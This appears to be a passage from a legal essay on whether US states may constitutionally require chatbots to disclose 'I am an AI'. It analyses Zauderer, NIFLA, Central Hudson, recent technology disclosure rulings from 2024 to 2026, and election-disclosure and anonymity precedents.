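White based the lenient test on the interests of consumers. The Constitution protects advertising mainly because consumers value the information in it, as the Court had held in *Virginia Pharmacy*. That reason gives little support to an advertiser who wants to leave out a fact, because his customers would then be less informed. White therefore called the advertiser's constitutional interest in withholding a fact "minimal". Zauderer's lawyer, Alan Morrison, had argued for the consumers in *Virginia Pharmacy*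 and won, and White now used the reasoning from that case against Zauderer.

Under the resulting test, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which a service is available, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. A challenger can't win merely by showing that a less restrictive alternative exists or that the law addresses only part of the problem. But an unjustified or unduly burdensome disclosure requirement may still violate the First Amendment by discouraging advertising.

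That limit also follows from the interests of consumers. A fact that confuses them doesn't help them, and requiring a notice so long that sellers stop advertising leaves consumers with less information. The argument is also weak when the Constitution protects speech for the speaker's own sake. A voter might like to know a campaigner's religion, but that wouldn't make the campaigner's interest in not disclosing it minimal.

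Ohio had also defended its ban on drawings as consumer protection, arguing that pictures can manipulate people subconsciously and that this is hard to prove about any particular picture. White dismissed these claims as "unsupported assertions" and told the state to pursue misleading pictures case by case. Ohio could therefore require Zauderer to add a fact to his advertisement but could not make him remove an accurate drawing.

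Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had exaggerated the difference between requiring disclosure and prohibiting speech. He would have made Ohio show that its disclosure rule directly advanced a substantial interest and went no further than reasonably necessary, much as in *Central Hudson*. In 2018 the Court moved partway toward his position.

### What *NIFLA* changed

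In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four against two notices that California required pregnancy centers to display. Many of these centers exist to discourage abortion. Centers with a medical license had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost family planning, including abortion, and give a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to say that they were not licensed medical facilities.

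Justice Clarence Thomas refused to apply *Zauderer* to the notice about abortion because the notice described the state's services rather than the center's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". He treated the notice as a content-based rule, which would normally face strict scrutiny, but found that it would fail even intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the law exempted most of the state's nearly 1,000 community clinics and that California could have advertised its programs itself.

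The notice for unlicensed centers is a closer parallel to "I am an AI", because it made the centers disclose a fact about themselves that clients might not have known. Thomas didn't decide whether *Zauderer* applied to this notice, but held that California would probably lose even under *Zauderer*, because the state had to prove that the notice was justified and not unduly burdensome.

California had offered little proof. At oral argument, its lawyer denied that the law was meant to address women visiting the centers without realizing what they were. The state also pointed to no evidence that clients mistook the staff for licensed professionals, so the harm looked hypothetical. The notice was also burdensome, because a billboard that said "Choose Life" would have had to carry 29 more words from the government, in as many as 13 languages. And the law covered a center that offered pregnancy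 tests but not a shop across the street that sold contraceptives, though clients were just as likely to think the shop had a license.

*NIFLA* is hard to reconcile with how easily White found deception in 1985. One explanation is that Ohio had a plausible theory about who was being misled, while California had disclaimed the most obvious one. Thomas said the Court had no view on a similar notice that was "better supported or less burdensome", so a state with better evidence might succeed.

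The case's connection to abortion may also explain part of the result. Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by three other justices, wrote in a concurrence that California seemed to have targeted the pregnancy centers for their beliefs. A disclosure rule for all sales software would not raise that suspicion.

Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that nearly every disclosure law requires someone to deliver a particular message, so the majority's reasoning could endanger much ordinary regulation. His examples included signs showing where the stairs are and a requirement that hospitals tell parents about child seats. Thomas replied that the Court was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or disclosures of uncontroversial facts about commercial products. Breyer thought this reassurance was too vague to prevent lawsuits.

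### When a fact is uncontroversial

Nobody in *NIFLA* disputed that California offered the programs its notice described. The Court seems to have found the notice controversial because of its topic. If so, a true statement about a divisive subject would be harder to compel than a true statement about court costs.

Lower courts have not settled how far this goes. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a 2019 decision in which the federal appeals court for the western states upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The judges acknowledged disagreement about the danger, but said the rule didn't make shops take sides in "a heated political controversy". Later, courts blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate. Neither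 is much of a political issue, but the courts blocked the warnings because they would have made sellers endorse one side of a scientific dispute about the risk.

The disclosure "I am an AI" should pass on either reading. AI is now a political issue, but saying "I am an AI" doesn't mean taking a position on it, and a dealer knows whether software is writing the replies in his chat window. The case would be harder if a human employee edited the software's drafts or took over partway through the chat, since "I am an AI" might then be partly false.

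Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be informally distinguishing disclosures that explain how a product works from those that suggest it is harmful. They don't present this as a rule, but it fits the cases fairly well. Courts that draw this distinction would be more likely to uphold a law requiring a plain statement that Megan is software.

### Purposes other than preventing deception

White wrote only about preventing deception, and companies often argue that *Zauderer* does not apply to laws with other purposes. Many courts have disagreed and applied the test to country-of-origin labels on meat, warnings about sugar and a rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their shares. Other judges treat *Central Hudson* as the normal test for commercial speech and *Zauderer* as a narrow exception. Partly for this reason, the trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta* applied *Central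 Hudson* to a California law on AI training data in 2026. The Supreme Court declined in *NIFLA* to decide which state interests are sufficient.

The broader reading fits White's reasoning better. If an advertiser's interest in hiding a fact is small because consumers benefit from knowing it, that interest is just as small when the state requires disclosure to protect health rather than to prevent fraud. But the narrower reading has the practical advantage of stopping the state from making private businesses publish whatever it thinks consumers should know.

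A bot disclosure law can satisfy either reading if the state can show that people mistake software for a person. A bot's use of a human name, such as Megan, is some evidence that they do. But the evidence may weaken with time. If most customers come to assume that any sales chat is software, a bot that doesn't disclose what it is will mislead few of them, and a dealer could reasonably compare the required notice to the one in *NIFLA*.

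### What counts as commercial speech

In *Central Hudson*, the Court described commercial speech both as speech "proposing a commercial transaction" and as expression "related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". A sales pitch fits both descriptions, but a company's public report on the risks of its product may fit neither. Appeals judges in California have applied strict scrutiny to some reporting requirements that would have made companies give opinions about harmful content.

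A profit motive alone does not make speech commercial. Newspapers make money, and the Court noted in *Riley* that a person "is no less a speaker" for being paid. Judges also consider what the speech does, such as whether it promotes a product. A chatbot's speech can therefore be commercial in one part of a conversation and not in another.

### "I am an AI" under each test

Suppose the customer's state requires any software that sells goods or services to consumers to say "I am an AI" in its first message, and the dealer sues.

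The state would ask the judge to apply *Zauderer*. The disclosure is factual and only four words long, and it relates to preventing deception, since a customer who meets "Megan" may well think she is a person. The dealer could object that the disclosure describes the seller, not the terms of the warranty. The state could answer with *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the Court upheld a federal law that made certain firms identify themselves in advertisements as debt relief agencies that help people file for bankruptcy. A law firm complained that the label would confuse the public, but the Court applied *Zauderer* and noted that firms could adjust the wording.

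*NIFLA* is the dealer's best precedent, so the state should avoid California's mistakes. It should collect evidence that customers mistake sales software for people, apply the law to all businesses that use such software, and let each business choose its own wording for the disclosure. The state would then probably win.

FIRE, the free speech group that supported an appeal in *Garcia*, argues against broader laws in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. It accepts that a state may compel uncontroversial facts to prevent deception in a commercial transaction, but argues that this exception can't justify bills that require labels on almost all AI-generated media, whatever the subject. Labels can also make honest people look deceptive and make an unlabeled fake more convincing. The dealer could object similarly about Megan, since an honest dealer would lose some sales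 and a customer who saw no notice might wrongly conclude that he was talking to a person. These criticisms are fair, but they are mostly about whether the rule is wise, and under *Zauderer* a judge would leave much of that to the legislature.

Under *Central Hudson*, a judge would first ask whether Megan's pitch misleads customers by implying that she is a person. If so, the Constitution wouldn't protect the misleading version, and the state would win easily. If not, the state would need evidence that the notice does some good, and experiments on disclosure have had mixed results. The dealer could also propose a narrower rule that software must answer truthfully when a customer asks whether it is a person. But a customer who suspects nothing won't ask, so a short notice seems a reasonable fit. The state would probably still win, but it would need a stronger factual record.

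Strict scrutiny would make the outcome much less certain, and the dealer would probably have the better odds. The dealer would cite *Riley* and argue that the state could warn the public about sales software or prosecute dealers who lie. Those alternatives work less well here because North Carolina could publish a fundraiser's percentages itself, but a public campaign can't tell this customer that this particular Megan is software. Brennan's footnote would also help the state. Even so, the state would have to show that a compelling interest was at stake in an ordinary sale, and a judge who shared Scalia's view would want proof that the dealer had deceived someone.

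### If the software gives political advice

Now suppose a taxpayers' group uses the same software to persuade voters to reject a school bond. Nobody is selling anything, so the state can't rely on *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*. The notice would interrupt a political argument, and a judge would probably start with strict scrutiny unless the state could defend the notice as an election disclosure, which gets exacting scrutiny.

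The group would have a strong claim of its own, because the argument against the bond is its message even if software chose the words. It could cite Brennan's example of a speaker required to begin with cost overruns. The state could reply that "I am an AI" isn't an argument against anything and resembles the professional status Brennan would have let North Carolina make fundraisers disclose. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a footnote from 1988. A rule for all political chatbots would be at serious risk of being struck down, more so than one that applied only to software posing as a particular human being.

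Adding a sales pitch wouldn't necessarily help the state. If the group used the software to argue against the bond and ask for a donation in the same message, the group could say that the two were intertwined, as they were for the fundraisers in *Riley*.

### If the software is a free companion

Next, suppose the software is a free companion chatbot. Most of what it writes proposes no transaction. The user may be talking about a divorce or pretending to captain a spaceship, so the conversation doesn't relate "solely" to anyone's economic interests. The conversation doesn't become commercial just because the company may later earn money from advertisements or subscriptions.

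The result may depend on where the notice appears. A judge could plausibly treat a notice on the sign-up page as commercial speech, even if the basic version is free, because it describes a product the company is offering. A notice in the middle of the conversation looks more like a line the state has forced into a story, so the company would have a much better argument for strict scrutiny. If the chatbot paused to sell a premium subscription, that message would be commercial, and the state could more easily attach a notice to it.

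The state would also have more trouble showing deception. Someone who downloads an app that calls itself an AI companion presumably knows what it is, at least at the start. The state might argue that some users, especially children, come to believe otherwise, as the mother in *Garcia* alleged about Character.AI, or that reminders protect users from becoming too dependent. Preventing dependence is a health purpose, so the state couldn't rely on *Zauderer* for it in a court that limits the test to deception. A single notice at sign-up would probably survive, but repeated reminders to adults would be considerably harder to defend.

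### If the notice must add "and may manipulate you"

If the notice in Megan's warranty example instead had to say "I am an AI and may manipulate you," the speech would still be commercial, so the dealer couldn't demand strict scrutiny on the ground that it isn't. But *Zauderer* probably wouldn't cover a notice with this wording.

"Manipulate" expresses a judgment, and people disagree about when persuasion counts as manipulation. A dealer whose software only recites prices would have to accuse himself of something he wasn't doing. The word "may" doesn't solve this, since almost any salesperson may manipulate a customer. The dealer would compare the warning to those about acrylamide and glyphosate, probably correctly.

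The state would then have to satisfy *Central Hudson*, and it would probably lose. It would need evidence that sales software manipulates customers and that the warning reduces the harm. It couldn't simply assert that such methods work subconsciously and are hard to detect, because Ohio made that argument about pictures and lost. If the warning also covered harmless software, it would look more extensive than necessary.

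The dealer might also make a weaker objection, that the warning is meant to frighten people. Rebecca Tushnet's *More than a Feeling* (2014) points out that courts had struck down graphic smoking warnings while approving abortion disclosures and mandatory ultrasounds that appealed to emotion in much the same way. (A federal appeals court upheld a later set of graphic smoking warnings in 2024.) She argues that emotion is part of ordinary thinking, so the emotional effect of an otherwise valid disclosure shouldn't count against it, and judges should instead ask whether the disclosure is discriminatory or factually misleading. But "may manipulate you" could easily fail her test too, because it would mislead customers if the software doesn't manipulate anyone.

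The state would do better to require a description of the method and let customers judge it. It could require Megan to say, for example, "I am an AI, and I use what you tell me to adjust my sales pitch." If that is true of the software, customers learn something useful and the dealer does not have to call itself a manipulator.

New York has a similar rule for prices. Sellers covered by the law must tell customers, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." According to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*, a federal judge upheld the notice under *Zauderer* in October 2025 and thought it irrelevant that sellers would prefer not to display it. Retailers appealed. A brief supporting them, described in the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Second Circuit to Strike Down Algorithm-Phobic New York Disclaimer Law* (2026), compares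 the notice to cigarette warnings. The comparison seems strained because the notice doesn't say that the price is unfair or harmful, though some customers will take it that way.

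## Court rulings on technology disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, courts reviewed several laws that required technology companies to disclose information about their services to the public or the government. None of these laws required chatbots to identify themselves, but such a requirement would raise the same questions about which legal test applies and how much the audience's interest counts.

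| Case | What the company had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, August 2024) | Risks its services pose to children | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, September 2024) | How it defines and handles hate speech and similar content | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| *NetChoice v. Weiser* (Colorado, November 2025) | How social media affects minors' health | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
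| *xAI v. Bonta* (California, March 2026) | A summary of its training data | *Central Hudson* | In force during an appeal |
| *X Corp. v. James* (New York, August 2026) | How it monitors hate speech and similar content | *Zauderer* | Lawsuit dismissed |

All but the last of these rulings are preliminary, meaning the judges predicted who would win and decided whether the state could enforce the law in the meantime.

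### Reports on hate speech and risks to children

In 2022 California passed a law requiring large social media companies to report twice a year on how they moderate posts. Each company had to say whether it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how it handled such posts. The social network X sued. The trial judge allowed the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement to report on those categories.

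The appeals judges thought that a company gives its opinion on a political dispute when it explains what it counts as hate speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the judges suggested a state could still make companies disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. The judges took users' interest in this information seriously, but reasoned that users would still learn something useful if a company disclosed only whether it moderated certain kinds of speech, without having to define them.

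X also challenged New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which covers nearly the same categories, but this time it lost. Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* that X objected to disclosing "highly sensitive and controversial speech" under threat of lawsuits and large fines. Judge John Cronan instead described the reports as "purely factual and uncontroversial information", a phrase from *Zauderer*.

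New York belongs to a different federal circuit, which partly explains the difference. In *Volokh v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit considered another New York law, on how social media companies respond to "hateful conduct". Eugene Volokh, a legal blogger and co-author of *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, and the video site Rumble had challenged the law. The judges said they would apply *Zauderer* if the law only made companies disclose how they respond to complaints about content. They asked New York's highest court whether the law could be read that way. In June 2026 that court concluded that companies don't have to follow the state's definition of hateful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026).

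A company's moderation policy is a fact, since X either has a rule against harassment or doesn't, but it also reflects the company's views about what harassment is. A judge will see disclosure of the policy as factual if they focus on its existence, or as compelled opinion if they focus on the views behind it.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* was easier to classify. Another California law required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use. Businesses had to identify any risk that their handling of data would seriously harm children and plan how to reduce it. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit found that the law made businesses give their opinions on what content might harm children and that the reports had no connection to any sale, so it applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

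The reports would have done little for listeners directly. The law required businesses to give them to the attorney general on request but kept them confidential, so parents couldn't use them to compare services. The court thought California could instead educate parents and children or encourage companies to offer content filters. The rest of the children's law remained in dispute. Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California’s Internet Safety Injunction* (2026) reports that the law was back before the Ninth Circuit in January 2026, after NetChoice won another injunction.

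### What goes into an AI model

*xAI v. Bonta* concerns AB 2013, a California law on AI training data whose first deadline was January 1, 2026. Developers who offer a generative AI system to Californians, even free of charge, must post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The law lists 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how much data they contain;
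- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

xAI, Musk's AI company, asked Judge Jesus Bernal to block the law while its lawsuit continued, and he refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning.

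Bernal first concluded that the summaries were commercial speech, although they don't advertise anything. He followed Ninth Circuit decisions that treat a disclosure as commercial if it informs people about "actual or potential" transactions. The summaries met that standard because they help people choose among competing AI models. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data.

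xAI suspected a political motive. It argued that California was attacking supposedly biased data in order to change what xAI's models say. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this, and noted that the passage about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation that supported the bill. Some people might choose a model by the perceived politics of its training data, but he thought they were entitled to do so.

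Bernal gave the audience's interests more weight than any other judge. He repeated the Supreme Court's point that the First Amendment protects commercial speech partly for consumers' benefit, and used it to support a regulation.

The judge said he might be inclined to find that the summaries satisfied *Zauderer*, but that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. He therefore applied *Central Hudson*, a stricter test than xAI had proposed. By his account, the company had called *Zauderer* the right standard at this step.

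Under *Central Hudson*, Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial state interest. Later evidence might also show that the summaries were of little practical use or that California demanded more than it needed. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI lost at this stage partly because it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

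The idea that consumer curiosity is not enough to justify a disclosure law goes back at least to *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996). Vermont required labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone because consumers wanted to know, and did not claim that the milk was unsafe. A federal appeals court held that this interest could not justify compelling even an accurate statement. Many shoppers would disagree, but the rule stops a state from making companies answer every question that interests the public.

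California has a better argument than Vermont did, because the data used to train a model affects how well it works. But the summaries companies have posted are vague. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes OpenAI's summary, which groups its data into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Users would find it hard to choose a chatbot on that basis. More detail would help them, but it would also strengthen xAI's complaint that the law exposes its trade secrets.

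xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. According to Popular AI, the company now wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

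California takes some risk in how it describes consumers' interests. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* quotes California's claim of "an important governmental interest" in transparency, but Bernal doubted that transparency for its own sake would be enough. California also argues that the summaries help people work out where a model's biases come from. That is a sensible use, but the argument gives xAI another chance to argue that the law is about politics.

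A brief supporting the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) carries a similar risk. In it, the Knight Institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". The more the summaries matter to citizens, the more easily xAI can argue that they aren't commercial speech.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and developers must still post their summaries while the appeal is pending.

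### Warnings about mental health

A 2024 Colorado law required large social media platforms to give users under 18 research-supported information about how social media affects their brains and health. A platform could design its own system or show a pop-up when a minor had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to return at least every 30 minutes. Fines could reach $20,000 per violation, and each user affected counted as a separate violation.

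NetChoice sued in August 2025, and Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the requirement that November, before it took effect. He wrote in his *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that the law made companies give opinions on a matter of social, political and scientific concern. That was not commercial speech, so he applied strict scrutiny.

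Colorado had argued that the whole relationship between a platform and its users is commercial, because users exchange their attention and data for the service. Martínez thought this would make newspaper articles commercial speech too, since newspapers are sold. He looked instead at the compelled words. They were not an advertisement and did not refer to a particular product, and the companies had no economic reason to say them.

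If a disclosure counted as commercial only when the company had an economic reason to make it, hardly any compelled disclosure would qualify. States rarely need to compel statements that companies would profit from making, and Philip Zauderer had no financial reason to tell clients about court costs. Martínez had a stronger objection, which was that the companies had to tell minors what social media does to them, a question on which people disagree.

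The law let platforms choose their own wording, but Martínez considered that irrelevant because any wording would have to convey Colorado's belief that heavy use of social media may be risky. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in children's health, but concluded that the law was probably not the least restrictive way to protect it. The law already included one alternative, a provision requiring the state's education department to collect research on social media for schools.

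A court can block required warnings even when it treats them as commercial speech. Texas required pornographic websites to display warnings about the health effects of pornography. In an earlier stage of *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the federal appeals court for Texas compared the sites' landing pages to the entrance of a strip club and treated the warnings as commercial speech. It still blocked them, partly because the health claims were disputed.

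Minnesota's law goes further than Colorado's because its warning is for adults as well as minors. Users must acknowledge the warning when they sign in. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that people use the affected sites to read news, watch lectures and observe religious services. MPR News (2026) quotes NetChoice's claim that the warnings would "block, burden, and browbeat" users. NetChoice is thus citing listeners' interests to oppose a warning meant to help them. SAVE, a suicide prevention nonprofit based in Minnesota, supports the law.

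The state compares the companies to cigarette makers. In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in August, it accuses them of assuring the public that their platforms were safe "despite knowing better". If Minnesota can prove this, the label would correct a deception, which is what the Supreme Court created the *Zauderer* test to allow. The comparison is less convincing on the science, because cigarettes clearly cause cancer, while researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does and to whom.

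California and New York passed their own warning label laws in 2025. California's label attributes its warning to the U.S. Surgeon General, so users can tell whose opinion they are reading. The attribution would not satisfy Martínez, who objected to making the companies deliver the message at all.

### Do plain facts fare better?

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgments, and to connect those facts to a product people are choosing. These rulings mostly support that advice. Judges have let states enforce the requirements for training data summaries and New York's notice about personalized prices, but have blocked laws that made companies discuss harm to children.

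But the pattern is only approximate. X won in California and lost in New York, although the two cases concerned almost the same information. AB 2013 has survived only a preliminary ruling, and the judge thought the company challenging it might still win.

It is also hard to tell whether these rulings reflect a dislike of compelled opinions or a view of what counts as commercial speech. In all three cases in which strict scrutiny applied, the court had first decided that the disclosure was not commercial. But in the Texas case and the earlier rulings on cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, the state lost over disputed claims about a product's dangers even though the speech was commercial. A company's objection to endorsing such claims therefore seems to have some effect even when the speech is commercial.

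A state can also express an opinion by choosing which facts people must hear and how often. Colorado's law required its pop-up to include health information, so Martínez didn't have to rule on one that said only, "You have been here for an hour." That notice would state a plain fact, and seeing it once might be useful. If it came back every 30 minutes, most teenagers would understand that the state wanted them to log off.

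### Where "I am an AI" would fall

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a bot disclosure law violates the First Amendment. The closest decision is probably the one on New York's price notice, which also tells customers while they shop that software is involved.

"I am an AI" is a safer disclosure under the distinction between facts and opinions than almost any other in these cases. The dealer who uses Megan doesn't have to define hate speech, assess research on children's brains or reveal a trade secret. The state could also answer Forrest's question more easily than California could, because it requires only one short fact.

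The notice should also be more useful to listeners than a training data summary. Few people will look up a summary on a developer's website before they ask a chatbot a question, but Megan's customer would see the notice in the chat, in time to decide how far to trust the next message.

The state would still need to show more than consumer curiosity. If it had only a survey finding that most people want to know when they are talking to software, it would be in much the same position as Vermont in the milk case. Its case would be stronger with evidence that customers who mistook the software for a person made decisions they would otherwise have avoided.

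Whether the notice is commercial speech could depend on the judge's method. Bernal would ask whether the notice helps people with an actual or potential transaction, which it does in the warranty chat. Martínez would start with the words the law compels, and "I am an AI" is not an advertisement. But he accepted that a state may get a more lenient test when its law specifically targets commercial speech, so a law limited to sales software should be reasonably safe before either judge.

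Companion chatbots remain the harder case, especially if a law adds a health warning to the notice. In California, the outcome may depend largely on the Ninth Circuit's decision on AB 2013. If the court limits commercial speech to advertisements and sales pitches, requiring a notice in the middle of a companion chatbot's story would probably face strict scrutiny.

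## Election messages and the right to speak anonymously

A voter who argues about a school bond with software from the taxpayers' group has at least as much reason as Megan's customer to want to know what he is talking to. The Supreme Court has accepted for fifty years that voters need to know who is behind political messages, and it has upheld laws that make campaigns reveal their donors and put their names on advertisements. But the First Amendment protects political argument more strongly than any other speech, and the Court has struck down laws that made people sign it. A rule that political software must identify itself resembles both kinds of law in some ways, so how a judge rules depends largely on which comparison the judge finds more natural.

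### Telling voters who is paying

After the Watergate scandal, Congress required candidates and political committees to keep a record of everyone who gave them more than $10 and to publicly report anyone who gave more than $100. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down the same law's limits on campaign spending but upheld the disclosure rules. Unlike spending limits, disclosure rules don't cap how much a campaign can say.

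The Court still thought disclosure was a serious burden, because some people won't give to a cause if their names become public. It therefore applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a "substantial relation" between the rules and the government's important interests, here deterring corruption, enforcing contribution limits and informing voters. The Court reasoned that a list of donors informs voters by helping them place a candidate politically and predict whose interests he will serve in office. It also said that a group could claim an exemption by showing a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or harassment, and the Socialist Workers Party won one in 1982.

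In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), a conservative nonprofit wanted to promote its hostile film about Hillary Clinton with short television advertisements. Federal law required each advertisement to state who was responsible for it, in a message that stayed on screen for at least four seconds. Citizens United objected that this used up a large part of a ten-second advertisement. Eight justices upheld the requirement, including four who voted in the same case to lift restrictions on corporate election spending. Justice Kennedy wrote that transparency lets voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

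That is a listener interest, and the Court relied on it to make a political speaker say something. The Court applied it even to advertisements for a film, because the public has an interest in knowing who is talking about a candidate shortly before an election. Only Justice Thomas dissented on this point. He described how opponents of California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage had used public donor records to find and harass its supporters.

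The Court made the test harder to pass in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors, mostly people who had given more than $5,000. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it had hardly ever used them for that, and it had accidentally published nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, holding that a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to the state's interest, although the state does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

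California had collected the names for its own use, so donors and voters learned nothing from them. That makes the case a poor guide to laws that inform the public, but lower courts have applied its narrow tailoring requirement to election disclosures too. Even under that requirement, federal appeals courts upheld a Rhode Island rule in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021) and a San Francisco rule in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), both of which required political advertisements to list some of the donors behind them.

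If a judge applied exacting scrutiny, the state would have a reasonable chance of defending a rule that the taxpayers' group must tell voters its software is an AI. The required notice is shorter than the one in *Citizens United*, and it corrects a mistake that voters may well make. The group could reply that voters already know from its name who is responsible, and that knowing what software it uses adds nothing. But a voter who thinks he is chatting with a volunteer may take the conversation as a sign that people in his town care enough about the bond to give up their evenings, and one person with a language model can create that impression in thousands of homes at once.

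### Leaflets without names

Los Angeles banned handbills that didn't carry the names and addresses of the people who wrote and distributed them. The city fined Manuel Talley $10 for handing out leaflets that urged a boycott of businesses selling the products of companies that discriminated against Black, Mexican and Asian workers. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down the ordinance. Justice Black wrote that persecuted groups had sometimes been able to criticize those in power "either anonymously or not at all". The city said it wanted to catch people responsible for fraud and libel, but its ordinance applied to every handbill.

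*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) is closer to the school bond example. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. She signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". A school official complained, and the state fined her $100 for leaving off her name and address. Seven Supreme Court justices sided with McIntyre.

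Ohio argued that voters needed to know the author's name. Justice Stevens answered that the name of a private citizen a reader doesn't recognize does little to help them judge a leaflet. He also thought that the author's name is part of a document's content, which the author may include or leave out, and that the state can't require it simply because voters would find it relevant. Ohio also argued that the requirement helped prevent fraud, but other Ohio laws already banned false statements in campaigns.

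McIntyre was one person with a leaflet, while the *Citizens United* rules applied to organizations that paid for broadcast advertising. That only partly explains why the cases came out differently, and the justices disagree about which disclosure rules the Constitution allows. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court let Washington State release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) points out that some justices thought this case and *McIntyre* should have had the same outcome. Justice Scalia would have allowed both disclosure rules, and Justice Thomas would have allowed neither.

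Stevens's reason for thinking that readers could do without McIntyre's name is weaker as an argument against a bot label. He quoted a New York court's observation that people can see when a leaflet is anonymous and take that into account. A voter who receives a fluent message signed "Dave from Maple Street" can't see in the same way that software wrote it.

Other parts of his opinion help the taxpayers' group. He wrote that anonymity lets an unpopular author keep readers from prejudging an argument because they dislike the person making it. The group could say it is in the same position, since many voters dislike AI and a notice at the top of the chat encourages them to dismiss a sound argument about the bond.

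### A label on three Canadian films

In the early 1980s, California state senator Barry Keene wanted to show his constituents three films from the National Film Board of Canada, one about nuclear war and two about acid rain. The Justice Department had classified the films as "political propaganda" under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, so the film board's American office had to attach a notice identifying the foreign government it worked for. Keene sued because he feared voters would think less of a politician who showed foreign propaganda, and he had a poll to support this fear.

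Keene lost five to three in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). Stevens, who later wrote *McIntyre*, reasoned that the notice gave viewers more information without keeping the films from anyone, and that Keene could add his own explanation. Stevens thought this was better than withholding information from people for fear they would misunderstand it. The words "political propaganda" appeared in the statute but not on the notice, and the statute defined them broadly enough to include accurate advocacy.

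The decision is probably the best precedent for a state that wants to label political software outside campaign finance law. It involved political speech that was neither false nor commercial, and the Court accepted the audience's interest in knowing the source. But the source was a foreign government, which has weaker claims than a group of local taxpayers, and Keene objected mainly to the statute's wording. The Court did not have to decide whether the state could make him, an American speaker, introduce the films with a warning.

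Justice Blackmun's dissent in *Keene* argued that ordinary people hear "propaganda" as an insult whatever Congress meant by it, so officially classifying films that way would discourage people from showing them. Congress seems to have come to agree, since it replaced the term with "informational materials" in 1995. The same problem applies to AI labels, so a legislature that wants to follow *Keene* should choose neutral wording.

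### Duties on the companies in between

After Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 election, Maryland required larger websites, including those of newspapers, to publish who had bought each political advertisement and how much they had paid, and to keep records for state inspectors. The *Washington Post*, the *Baltimore Sun* and several other publishers sued.

In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and nearby states, blocked the law as applied to them. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson distinguished it from the rules in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*, which applied to people taking part in politics themselves. A candidate who finds disclosure annoying will usually advertise anyway. A website has little reason to comply, since it can refuse political advertisements and sell the space to someone else, and Google did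 stop accepting them in Maryland. The law was meant to inform voters, but such refusals would have meant they heard less from candidates.

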